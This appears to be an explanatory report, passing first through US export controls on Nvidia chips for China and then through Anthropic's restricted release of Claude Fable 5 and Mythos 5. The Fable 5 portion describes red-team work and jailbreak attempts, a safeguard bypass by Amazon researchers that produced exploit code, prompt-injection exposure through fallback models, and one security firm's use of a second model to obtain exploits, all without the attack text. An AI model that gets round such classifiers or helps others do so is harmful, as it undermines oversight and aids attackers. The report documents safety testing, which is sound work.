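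A shortage of chips is a better argument for the 2023 ban than for the weakened chips that came before it. Under the 2022 rule, a Chinese company could buy as many A800s and H800s as it could afford and Nvidia could supply. The rule relied entirely on making each chip less useful, and the reduction was too small to matter much for training. The government tried to make chips scarce only when the bureau stopped the sales, and even then companies could get around the ban by smuggling chips or renting computing power abroad.

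The bureau's choice of measure also caused much of the delay. If it had used the computing score alone in October 2022, Nvidia could not have sold either chip in China without a licence. Instead, Chinese companies had a year to buy the chips, and the largest could afford far more of them than DeepSeek could. Zhao and colleagues name Alibaba and ByteDance, alongside Google, Meta and xAI, among the companies with training clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips.

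## From the H20 to the H200

In November 2023, weeks after the new rule ended sales of the A800 and H800, Nvidia announced three more chips for China. The rule no longer restricted chips by the speed of the links between them, so Nvidia restored the link speed and cut computing power. The best known of the three, the H20, was poor at training large models but very good at running them. Over the next three years the American government restricted the H20, allowed its sale again in exchange for a share of the revenue, and then permitted the H200, which has more than six times the computing power. By then the Chinese government was limiting how many American chips its companies could buy.

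### Total processing performance and density

The October 2023 rule uses two measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. TPP is the new name for the 2022 computing score, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length. Manufacturers have to use whichever bit length gives the highest score. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor silicon in square millimetres.

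The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the changes were meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match one restricted chip. The H100, for example, has a TPP of about 15,800 and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. If Nvidia had divided the design into four smaller chips, each would have had a TPP of about 3,950, below the old threshold of 4,800. But the density would still have been about 19, so the new rule would have restricted all four. Ten smaller chips, with a TPP of about 1,580 each, would have avoided the restriction, but the buyer would have had to connect ten times as many chips.

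The rule has two tiers. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a law firm's summary, gives the thresholds for the lower tier.

| TPP | Performance density | Exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence needed, usually refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence needed, usually refused |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Exporter notifies the bureau, which may require a licence |
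| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Exporter notifies the bureau, which may require a licence |

Chips that manufacturers neither design nor market for data centres, such as those for gaming, are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 148 × 16, or 2,368, 1.3% below the 2,400 line. Nvidia made the H20 from the same large piece of silicon as the H100 and disabled much of it. The disabled parts still count towards the area, so the density is 2,368 divided by 814, or 2.9, which is also below the 3.2 line. Nvidia could therefore sell the chip in China without a licence or a notification.

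### How far the H20 fell short

Published estimates of the H20's performance conflict. Some press reports put it only 28% behind the H100. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology think tank, cites an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful than the H200. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 and more memory, so the estimates can't both be right about computing power, and the chips' specifications show which one is.

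| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 148 trillion | About 990 trillion | About 990 trillion |
| TPP | 2,368 | About 15,800 | About 15,800 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,000 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s |
| NVLink speed | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's computing power, but it has 20% more memory and can read that memory 19% faster. The 2023 rule set no limits on memory size or speed.

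A model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 35 billion parameters takes up 70 GB at 16 bits per parameter, which the H100 reads in about 21 milliseconds and the H20 in about 17.5. Each token also requires roughly two operations per parameter, which take the H20 less than half a millisecond and the H100 far less. Because both chips spend nearly all their time reading memory, the H20 can write at most 57 tokens a second for a single user, compared with 48 for the H100.

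The H20 loses this lead when many people use the model at once. The chip can read the parameters once and use them for every user's next token, so the arithmetic grows with the number of users while the reading stays the same. The arithmetic starts to take longer than the reading at about 37 users on the H20 and nearly 300 on the H100. In practice the chip also has to store and read each user's conversation, which helps the H20 because it has 26 GB left for conversations and the H100 has only 10 GB.

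In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters, so its computing power matters most. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s in eight weeks. At the same efficiency, the run would have taken about a year on the same number of H20s, or eight weeks on about 13,700 of them. The H20's lower computing power was a much larger handicap for training than the H800's slow links.

The H20's limits were still poorly matched to what American officials wanted to prevent. For example, the chip is good at generating the sample answers used to train reasoning models. It also contained high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that Chinese manufacturers struggled to produce. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bureau restricted sales of this memory to China in 2024, but Chinese companies could still get it inside an H20.

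### The reversals of 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. The requirement came about 17 months after Nvidia announced the chip, and it restricted the features that the 2023 rule had left out. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and supplier orders it could no longer use.

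The restriction lasted about three months. In mid-July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. In August, the Congressional Research Service reports, the bureau approved the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI308, on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds. The research service questioned whether this was legal, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and another law bars the bureau from charging fees for export licences. Some former officials also objected to trading national security decisions for revenue.

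China's government then discouraged its companies from buying the H20. It raised security concerns about the chip and told companies to give priority to Chinese processors. It also effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. In September, China's competition regulator announced that Nvidia had broken supply terms the regulator set in 2020.

The Congressional Research Service thought Beijing might be using its complaints to press for better chips. The United States offered the H200 a few months later, which makes that plausible. But Beijing later restricted the H200 too, so bargaining can't be the whole explanation. Chinese companies also had less reason to want the H20's computing power by then. By one estimate, Huawei's best AI chip offered about 60% of an H100's performance, while the H20 offered 15% on paper. The H20 still had the advantages of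 Nvidia's software and faster memory.

### The H200 rule

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for 25% of the revenue, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, set out the details. The bureau had previously refused most applications for chips of this kind, but it would now consider each one on its merits if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second.

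Officials seem to have chosen these thresholds to suit existing chips, rather than leaving Nvidia to design chips around them as it had before. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB a second, just inside both limits. The H200 is well inside them. The bureau also limited the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, so Nvidia could not use it for a new chip designed to fall just below the limits.

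The H200 was an older chip, not a weakened version, because Nvidia sold the same chip to American customers. Chinese customers could buy it but not the next generation, called Blackwell, which had replaced it. Blackwell includes the B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000.

The bureau attached several conditions to protect American customers and keep track of the chips:

- Nvidia's total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
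- The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips perform as described.
- The buyer must screen its customers, and the applicant must list any remote users based in China and seven other countries, or owned by companies there.

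The laboratory tests were also meant to bring the H200 into the United States. A Taiwanese company makes the chip, so Nvidia could otherwise have shipped it straight to China. Tang and Tran note that the detour let the government collect a 25% tariff. A tariff on imports also avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

Tang and Tran doubt that the bureau could enforce the rest. Once a chip is in China, its owner can pass it on or use a shell company to hide who benefits from it, and American inspectors have little power to check. They also cite estimates that the rule would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026.

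### The chips in Hong Kong

Few of those chips reached mainland China. On the day the bureau released its rule, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was already saying China was rejecting the H200. As of February 2026, Nvidia had still reported no sales under the new policy. By May, the American government had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

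Beijing later let in limited numbers of H200s. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, officials had told companies by July that they could get permission to buy some H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should give priority to Chinese processors for running finished models. Several large internet companies each received about 10,000 chips. Beijing kept most of the rest out, and in early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people familiar with the matter. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have the electricity to run them.

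On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters report. Beijing's restrictions are the most likely reason, since there was little point in adding to a stockpile that China would not let in. But the American government had also issued new rules that week, and Nvidia had just changed its leadership.

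The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the stockpile. In late 2025 a server with eight H200s cost roughly $300,000 in China, judging by the prices Reuters reported. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 65,000 chips. So most of the 600,000 must have been unsold or sold in other quarters, unless the sources overestimated the number.

Chinese companies also kept ordering weaker products. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. At list prices the orders were worth over $35 billion, nearly 15 times the quarter's sales of licensed chips. However, these were orders rather than completed sales, and Beijing had already blocked one of Nvidia's graphics cards for China.

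### Smuggling

Chinese companies could also buy restricted chips from smugglers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, but said the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. About 140,000 chips would be far more than DeepSeek used to train V3, but far fewer than the January 2026 rule allowed.

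Prices give firmer evidence that the controls had some effect. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on China's unofficial market, around three times as much as a year earlier. A server with the newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Buyers could evidently find both, but few small companies could afford them. Beijing's own import restrictions partly caused the H200's high price.

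A smuggler needs a company outside China that can buy chips legally. American officials have suspected Megaspeed International, a Singapore firm, of sending Nvidia chips to China in violation of the export rules. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, an Associated Press report (Tang, 2026), says that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 following scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed.

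Chips that report their own location would make this harder. Nvidia has written software that can identify which country a chip is in, but Tang and Tran found that it apparently worked only on Blackwell chips. Early versions of the technology were accurate only to within a few hundred miles, which made them unreliable near a border. An investigator could still use the location data to decide which chips to look for first. Nvidia stressed that the software could not switch a chip off.

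### Renting chips abroad

A company can use a chip without importing it by renting time on one abroad. Tang and Tran call this a path of least resistance for companies that cannot buy the hardware, and describe Chinese customers who used intermediaries to hide their identities. A cloud provider can in principle monitor its customers more closely than a chip exporter can, because it measures their use to bill them, and it can cut them off at any time. But the American rules dealt mainly with chip shipments.

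The Biden administration tried to restrict renting in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still could not freely buy advanced chips, but they could use chips in someone else's data centre, as lawyers explained to Liu (2026) in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

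The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted remote access to advanced chips in November 2026. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. Under the rule, anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know it will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November, and that data centres already above the threshold had 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

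Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s or H200s. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 came to about 32 million, so the threshold would cover a data centre offering a Chinese company half as much. A customer could try to stay below the threshold by renting from several data centres. The bureau anticipated this by adding together data centres that share work over a network. A company could still rent from data centres that don't share work, but this would suit tasks that split easily, such as answering users' questions, better than training a single large model.

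In February, Tang and Tran had warned that if a customer can split a job among ten clusters, the threshold may have to be ten times lower to catch it. Providers would then have to monitor many more customers and compare activity across accounts, which would reduce the privacy of researchers and small companies with no connection to China. Some members of their working group thought a well-chosen threshold would avoid most of this, since ordinary users need far less computing power than a leading AI developer.

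The same rule also burdens companies outside China. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the bureau considers these countries likely routes for diversion. It exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters, so local companies need licences that their American competitors in the same country may not. Tighter rules on renting may also increase smuggling, as some customers who can no longer rent will try to buy.

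### Dependence or help for a rival

American officials and industry have defended the sales partly by arguing that they keep China dependent on American suppliers. Developers who can buy Nvidia's chips write their software for them, and rewriting it for another chip takes time and money. Chinese chipmakers also lose sales that would have paid for better designs. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". If this argument is right, Chinese chipmakers should grow faster when Nvidia cannot sell to their customers than when it can.

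The argument works only if the permitted chip is better than the Chinese alternatives. As Chinese chips improve, the United States has to allow exports of stronger chips to keep its customers, which helps explain the move from the H20 to the H200. A limit that rises this way keeps Chinese buyers a fixed distance behind the best American chips, but does not stop them from eventually reaching any given level of capability.

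Opponents reply that Chinese AI developers lack computing power more than anything else, and that American sales supply it while China builds its own chip industry. They argue that Beijing will guarantee its chipmakers enough customers whatever Nvidia sells, so Chinese chipmakers should grow either way and the sales will mainly improve Chinese AI models. Tang and Tran largely accept this argument. They expected China to rely on the H200 only until its own factories could produce enough chips, and found no sign that the sales were changing China's plans.

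Beijing's conduct in 2026 supports the opponents' view of Chinese policy. Officials reportedly allowed some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, in a ratio of 70:30. They allowed the H200 for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, and favoured Chinese chips for running models, so domestic manufacturers kept a large market while they improved. Like the Europeans who built Galileo, Beijing wanted independence from American technology as well as performance.

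The supporters were right that Chinese companies wanted the H200. A threefold rise in price suggests that many would have bought far more of the chips if their government had let them. But sales could create dependence only if the government also allowed them. By refusing most of the chips, Beijing also prevented much of the harm that opponents had feared, because chips stockpiled in Hong Kong could not be used to train models in mainland China. The decision left Chinese AI developers with higher prices and less computing power.

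It is harder to say whether American controls sped up China's chip industry. China adopted its plan for a self-sufficient semiconductor industry in 2014, long before the controls on AI chips, so it would probably have subsidised domestic chips anyway. But the controls gave Chinese customers a reason to want domestic chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records early warnings of this. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's prediction that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the American ones that the 2022 rule kept out. Many other comments raised the concern that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts.

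The frequent policy changes probably made this worse. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Washington restricted the H20, allowed it for a fee, and then offered the much better H200 on different terms. A Chinese company planning a data centre could not know which American chips it would be able to buy in a year, or whether its own government would let them in. Huawei plans to release a chip close to the H200 in performance at the end of 2027. Until then, Chinese companies that want comparable chips still have to get most of them from Nvidia.

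## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Nvidia made a different product for China each time the American rules changed, whereas Anthropic weakened its best AI model for the public without making a second one. On 9 June 2026 it released the model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone and had safety classifiers that pass some requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 was for a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software, and it lacked the cybersecurity classifiers. Three days later the American government put both under an export control, and Anthropic shut them off for all its customers.

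### Why Anthropic split the model

In April 2026 Anthropic released its previous model of this kind, Claude Mythos Preview, only to organisations that build or protect widely used software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the OpenBSD operating system, was 27 years old. Eleven partners and more than 40 other organisations got access so that they could fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic hoped to release models this capable to everyone once it could block their most dangerous answers.

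Fable 5 was the first attempt. Anthropic found that it scored about as well as Mythos 5 when its classifiers did not trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 when they did. In hacking, Fable 5 is therefore about as far behind Mythos 5 as Opus 4.8 is. Mythos 5 was much better than Opus 4.8 at writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a system, though Anthropic rated it only modestly above Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw in the core of Windows.

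Anthropic charged the same for both products, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. This suggests that it was not weakening Fable in order to charge more for Mythos. However, one of the blocks does protect Anthropic's business, the one on distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Anthropic says it blocks distillation because a rival could release the copied abilities without safeguards.

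### What happens to a flagged request

Suppose a user asks Fable 5 to write an exploit for a flaw in a company's web server.

1. The classifiers check both the request and what Fable writes in reply. They look for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and for attempts at a jailbreak.
2. A classifier flags the request, and Fable does not answer it.
3. In Anthropic's own apps, the request goes to Opus 4.8 and the user sees a notice. Developers who build Fable into their own software get a refusal message, according to claudekit's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, and can set their software to try another model.
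4. Opus 4.8 answers or refuses. It has safeguards of its own, so the user may get no exploit from it either.
5. Anthropic keeps the exchange for 30 days, as it does all traffic on these models, so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests.

Deciding what to flag is hard because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It wants to block everything in the most dangerous group, such as ransomware and sabotage of power stations, and allow everything in the safest, such as debugging and installing updates. The two middle groups contain tasks that may be harmful or legitimate, depending on who is asking. For example, a security firm hired to break into a bank's systems does much the same work as a thief. Anthropic blocked this kind of work in Fable 5 until it had better ways of limiting it to people it could trust.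 It meant to allow many of the milder tasks, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, but still blocked a large share of them.

Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers miss fewer dangerous ones. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a trick that gets slightly past the classifiers may unlock only harmless requests. Fable 5 had a larger margin than any earlier Anthropic model.

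The biology block was cruder, and sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but broadened the block because it was no longer sure that this was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic planned to narrow the block later.

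### The tests before release

Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback to Opus 4.8. That figure is an average over all users, most of whom are not biologists or security researchers, so a biologist could have triggered the fallback in almost every session. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.

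Anthropic was mainly concerned about universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour, rather than narrow ones, which unlock only one specific thing. Outsiders offered rewards for finding a universal jailbreak spent more than 1,000 hours trying and found none. One outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak methods, and the model complied with no request.

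The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got further, making progress towards a universal jailbreak in what Anthropic described as a brief initial testing window. That partial progress may lead nowhere, but it is a reason not to rely too much on the 1,000 hours, since a few skilled testers may find what a larger group misses. Anthropic thought preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. It aimed to make them so slow and costly to find that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them widely.

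Within days of the launch, someone publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with prompts alone. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

### The directive of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the American government. The directive required it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It did not affect Anthropic's other models.

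CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a shutdown for Americans. But the directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking their location would not have been enough, because the directive also covered foreigners in the United States. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everybody. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI developers to consider whether they needed ways to verify users' identities.

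The shutdown cut off the vetted defenders as well as the public. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5, but Mythos 5 had no cybersecurity classifiers to bypass.

### What the bypass exposed

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

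Anthropic argued that this gave an attacker nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws. All eight models it lists, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the exploit. If Anthropic is right, the researchers had reached only the safety margin. Classifiers that worked perfectly would still have passed the request to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws.

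Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described the flaws as minor and previously known and did not mention exploit code. The company had seen only part of the evidence by then, but this first account made the bypass sound less serious than its second account did.

Anthropic reported that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Officials may have worried less about these particular flaws than about what else the method could unlock in Fable 5, which has all of Mythos 5's hacking skill. But researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is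 hard to reconcile with a recall, unless officials thought even safeguards that strong were inadequate for this model.

Outside critics mostly discussed the government's response. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, introduced the news with "Well this is nuts". He was reacting to Anthropic's statement and had not tested the bypass. Anthropic's account is probably right about the capability, because Amazon and CAISI knew the details and could have contradicted it. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a lot of money at stake. It also tested only what was in Amazon's report, so it cannot rule out that someone could have taken the same method further.

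The two sides also disagreed about how secure a model's safeguards have to be. Anthropic argued that if every company had to recall a product over one narrow jailbreak, almost no new models would be released, because no developer can prevent such jailbreaks. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear technical grounds.

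### The return on 1 July

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It withdrew the directive on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Johnson reported for CyberScoop that both sides called the outcome an agreement. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power to run its own tests.

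Anthropic also trained a new classifier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes it as a single filter tuned to one technique. According to Anthropic, it blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, and in the rest the model may give information not detailed enough to help an attacker. A 99% block rate would not stop a patient attacker on its own. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. In practice, repeated attempts are likely to fail for the same reason, and they give Anthropic more chances to notice the attacker. The figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported, so it doesn't measure how well the safeguards would stop a new one.

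The fix, a new classifier, flagged more of ordinary programmers' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and many users concluded that Anthropic had made the model worse. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) recalls that an outside benchmark soon showed that the model had not changed; a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### A scale for jailbreaks

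The dispute lasted 18 days partly because nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic then drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
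- how many kinds of target or attack it works on;
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could learn about it.

If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide, the scoring stops at 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that was publicly disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but it would now score 0 because every security scanner detects the flaw.

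By Anthropic's account of the tests, the bypass that led to the directive would probably also score 0. Anthropic had an obvious interest in such a rule, having just lost its main product over a jailbreak. The rule is still sensible, since blocking what everyone can already do protects nobody. But under this rule, a safeguard can become unnecessary just because a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

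### What Anthropic loosened and tightened

Anthropic narrowed its blocks over the summer and released two further versions of the pair.

| Version | Cybersecurity in the public version | Biology in the public version | Who could use the full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Most security work goes to Opus 4.8 | Most requests go to Opus 4.8 | Project Glasswing partners |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, July | One more classifier, with more false alarms | Most requests still go to Opus 4.8 | A set of American organisations |
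| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September | Finding flaws allowed; writing exploits is not | Basic and medical questions mostly allowed; research goes to Opus models | A few American life scientists; vetted security teams from October |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November | Flagged requests still go to Opus 4.8 | Flagged requests go to the newer Opus 5 | Security teams and life scientists who pass vetting |

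The biggest change came on 1 September, when Anthropic let the public use Fable 5.1 to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that its newest cybersecurity safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests, partly because of this change. The biology safeguards triggered 85% less often on harmless elementary and medical questions than at Fable 5's launch. Fable 5.1 still could not write exploits, carry out test break-ins, or search programs for flaws without the source code.

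At the same time, Anthropic tightened its protection against copying. It stopped new developer accounts from editing the model's side of a conversation while keeping the record of its reasoning, because people had used such edits to extract that reasoning. It also began to relax its rule of storing customers' data for 30 days, which had been unpopular with businesses. Under a new system, large customers can keep the data on their own servers, where automated systems check it for misuse.

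### The cost to ordinary users

Anthropic's results for version 5.1 give a rough estimate of how much the safeguards reduce performance. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a set of 66 difficult computing tasks in fields such as physics simulation, mathematical proof and engineering design. paddo points out that none of them concerns hacking. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, the same model, scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the difference to tasks that triggered its cybersecurity safeguards, so false alarms lowered Fable's score by about 8%. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the true reduction could be noticeably smaller or larger. Anthropic had also run the test with its earlier, less precise safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November, lists a gap of only 0.7 points (75.3% against 74.6%) on a different test of scientific computing.

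Users also face a security risk when a classifier passes their work to an older model. Attackers can hide instructions in the web pages and files that a model reads, which is called prompt injection, and Opus 4.8 resists this less well than Fable 5.1. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against a strong attacker with the classifiers on, the classifiers passed 64% of requests to weaker models. Every successful attack came through one of those models, and none came through the 2,826 answers that Fable 5.1 gave itself. The tests resembled hacking, so the classifiers were supposed to trigger often, and they would pass on a smaller share of ordinary users' requests. But a company that wanted Fable's better protection would lose it on the requests that looked most suspicious.

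The classifiers held up well against people trying to misuse the model. Paddo reports that a security firm, Trajectory Labs, spent 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to get a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and failed. It obtained four exploits when it also used a second, weaker model. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak in Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. However, a jailbreak well below critical on Anthropic's scale can still help an attacker, and Trajectory Labs' four exploits show that testing Fable alone may understate what an attacker can do with several models.

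### Trusted access in practice

When Mythos 5 launched, organisations already using Mythos Preview could switch to it. Anthropic planned to give more defenders access in consultation with the American government, but had no clear timetable. It also planned a separate programme that would lift the biology safeguards for biologists but keep the cybersecurity ones, so each user would get only the restricted capability their work required.

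In August Anthropic began sharing some of Mythos 5's abilities without giving people direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code through a product called Claude Security. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot type instructions to the model, so they cannot directly ask it for an exploit. Anthropic was also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way. This requires much less vetting than direct access, but it helps only with tasks that someone has designed a product for.

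Security teams could apply for direct access from 6 October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access, each of which includes Mythos 5.1 and the newest Opus and Sonnet models. claudenews (2026), in *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use*, calls them Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. The Glasswing partners moved to Specialized Access. claudenews welcomed the finer distinctions, since a team hunting for malware needs less access than one that tests systems by attacking them, but noted that they leave a private company to decide what counts as responsible security research.

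Foreign organisations waited longest for access. Before the directive, Anthropic had announced plans to extend Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. The public version returned to users everywhere on 1 July. On 1 September, two months after the government withdrew the directive, Mythos 5.1 was still available only to American organisations, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about partners abroad.

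By November, a cheaper model also had the full version's abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, scored 67.6% on one hacking test with its safeguards switched off, compared with 61.7% for September's Mythos 5.1 and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic therefore has to block hacking in Opus 5.5 too, and it also offers security teams a less restricted version.

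In biology, the full version is also pulling ahead of other models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams of specialists used Mythos 5.2 to work on difficult research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the next biology threshold. He doubted that this kind of test would give advance warning of a later model reaching it.

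Flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, as they did in June, but Mythos has improved twice since then. The gap in hacking capability between the models available to the public and to vetted users has therefore probably widened, even though Fable now blocks fewer requests.

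## Models trained to be weaker at hacking

Anthropic can block Claude Fable 5's hacking skill because it runs the model on its own servers. A company that publishes a model's weights has to make the model itself worse at hacking instead. Anthropic experimented with this in April 2026 when it trained Claude Opus 4.7, although it kept that model's weights private. In October the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried it on Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, and measured the effect.

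### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 a week after announcing Project Glasswing, its restricted release of Mythos Preview. It wanted to test new safeguards against risky cybersecurity requests on a less capable model before offering one like Mythos to everyone. During training, Anthropic also experimented with ways to reduce the model's hacking skills more than its other skills. In the Opus 4.7 announcement, it did not describe these methods or report how well they worked.

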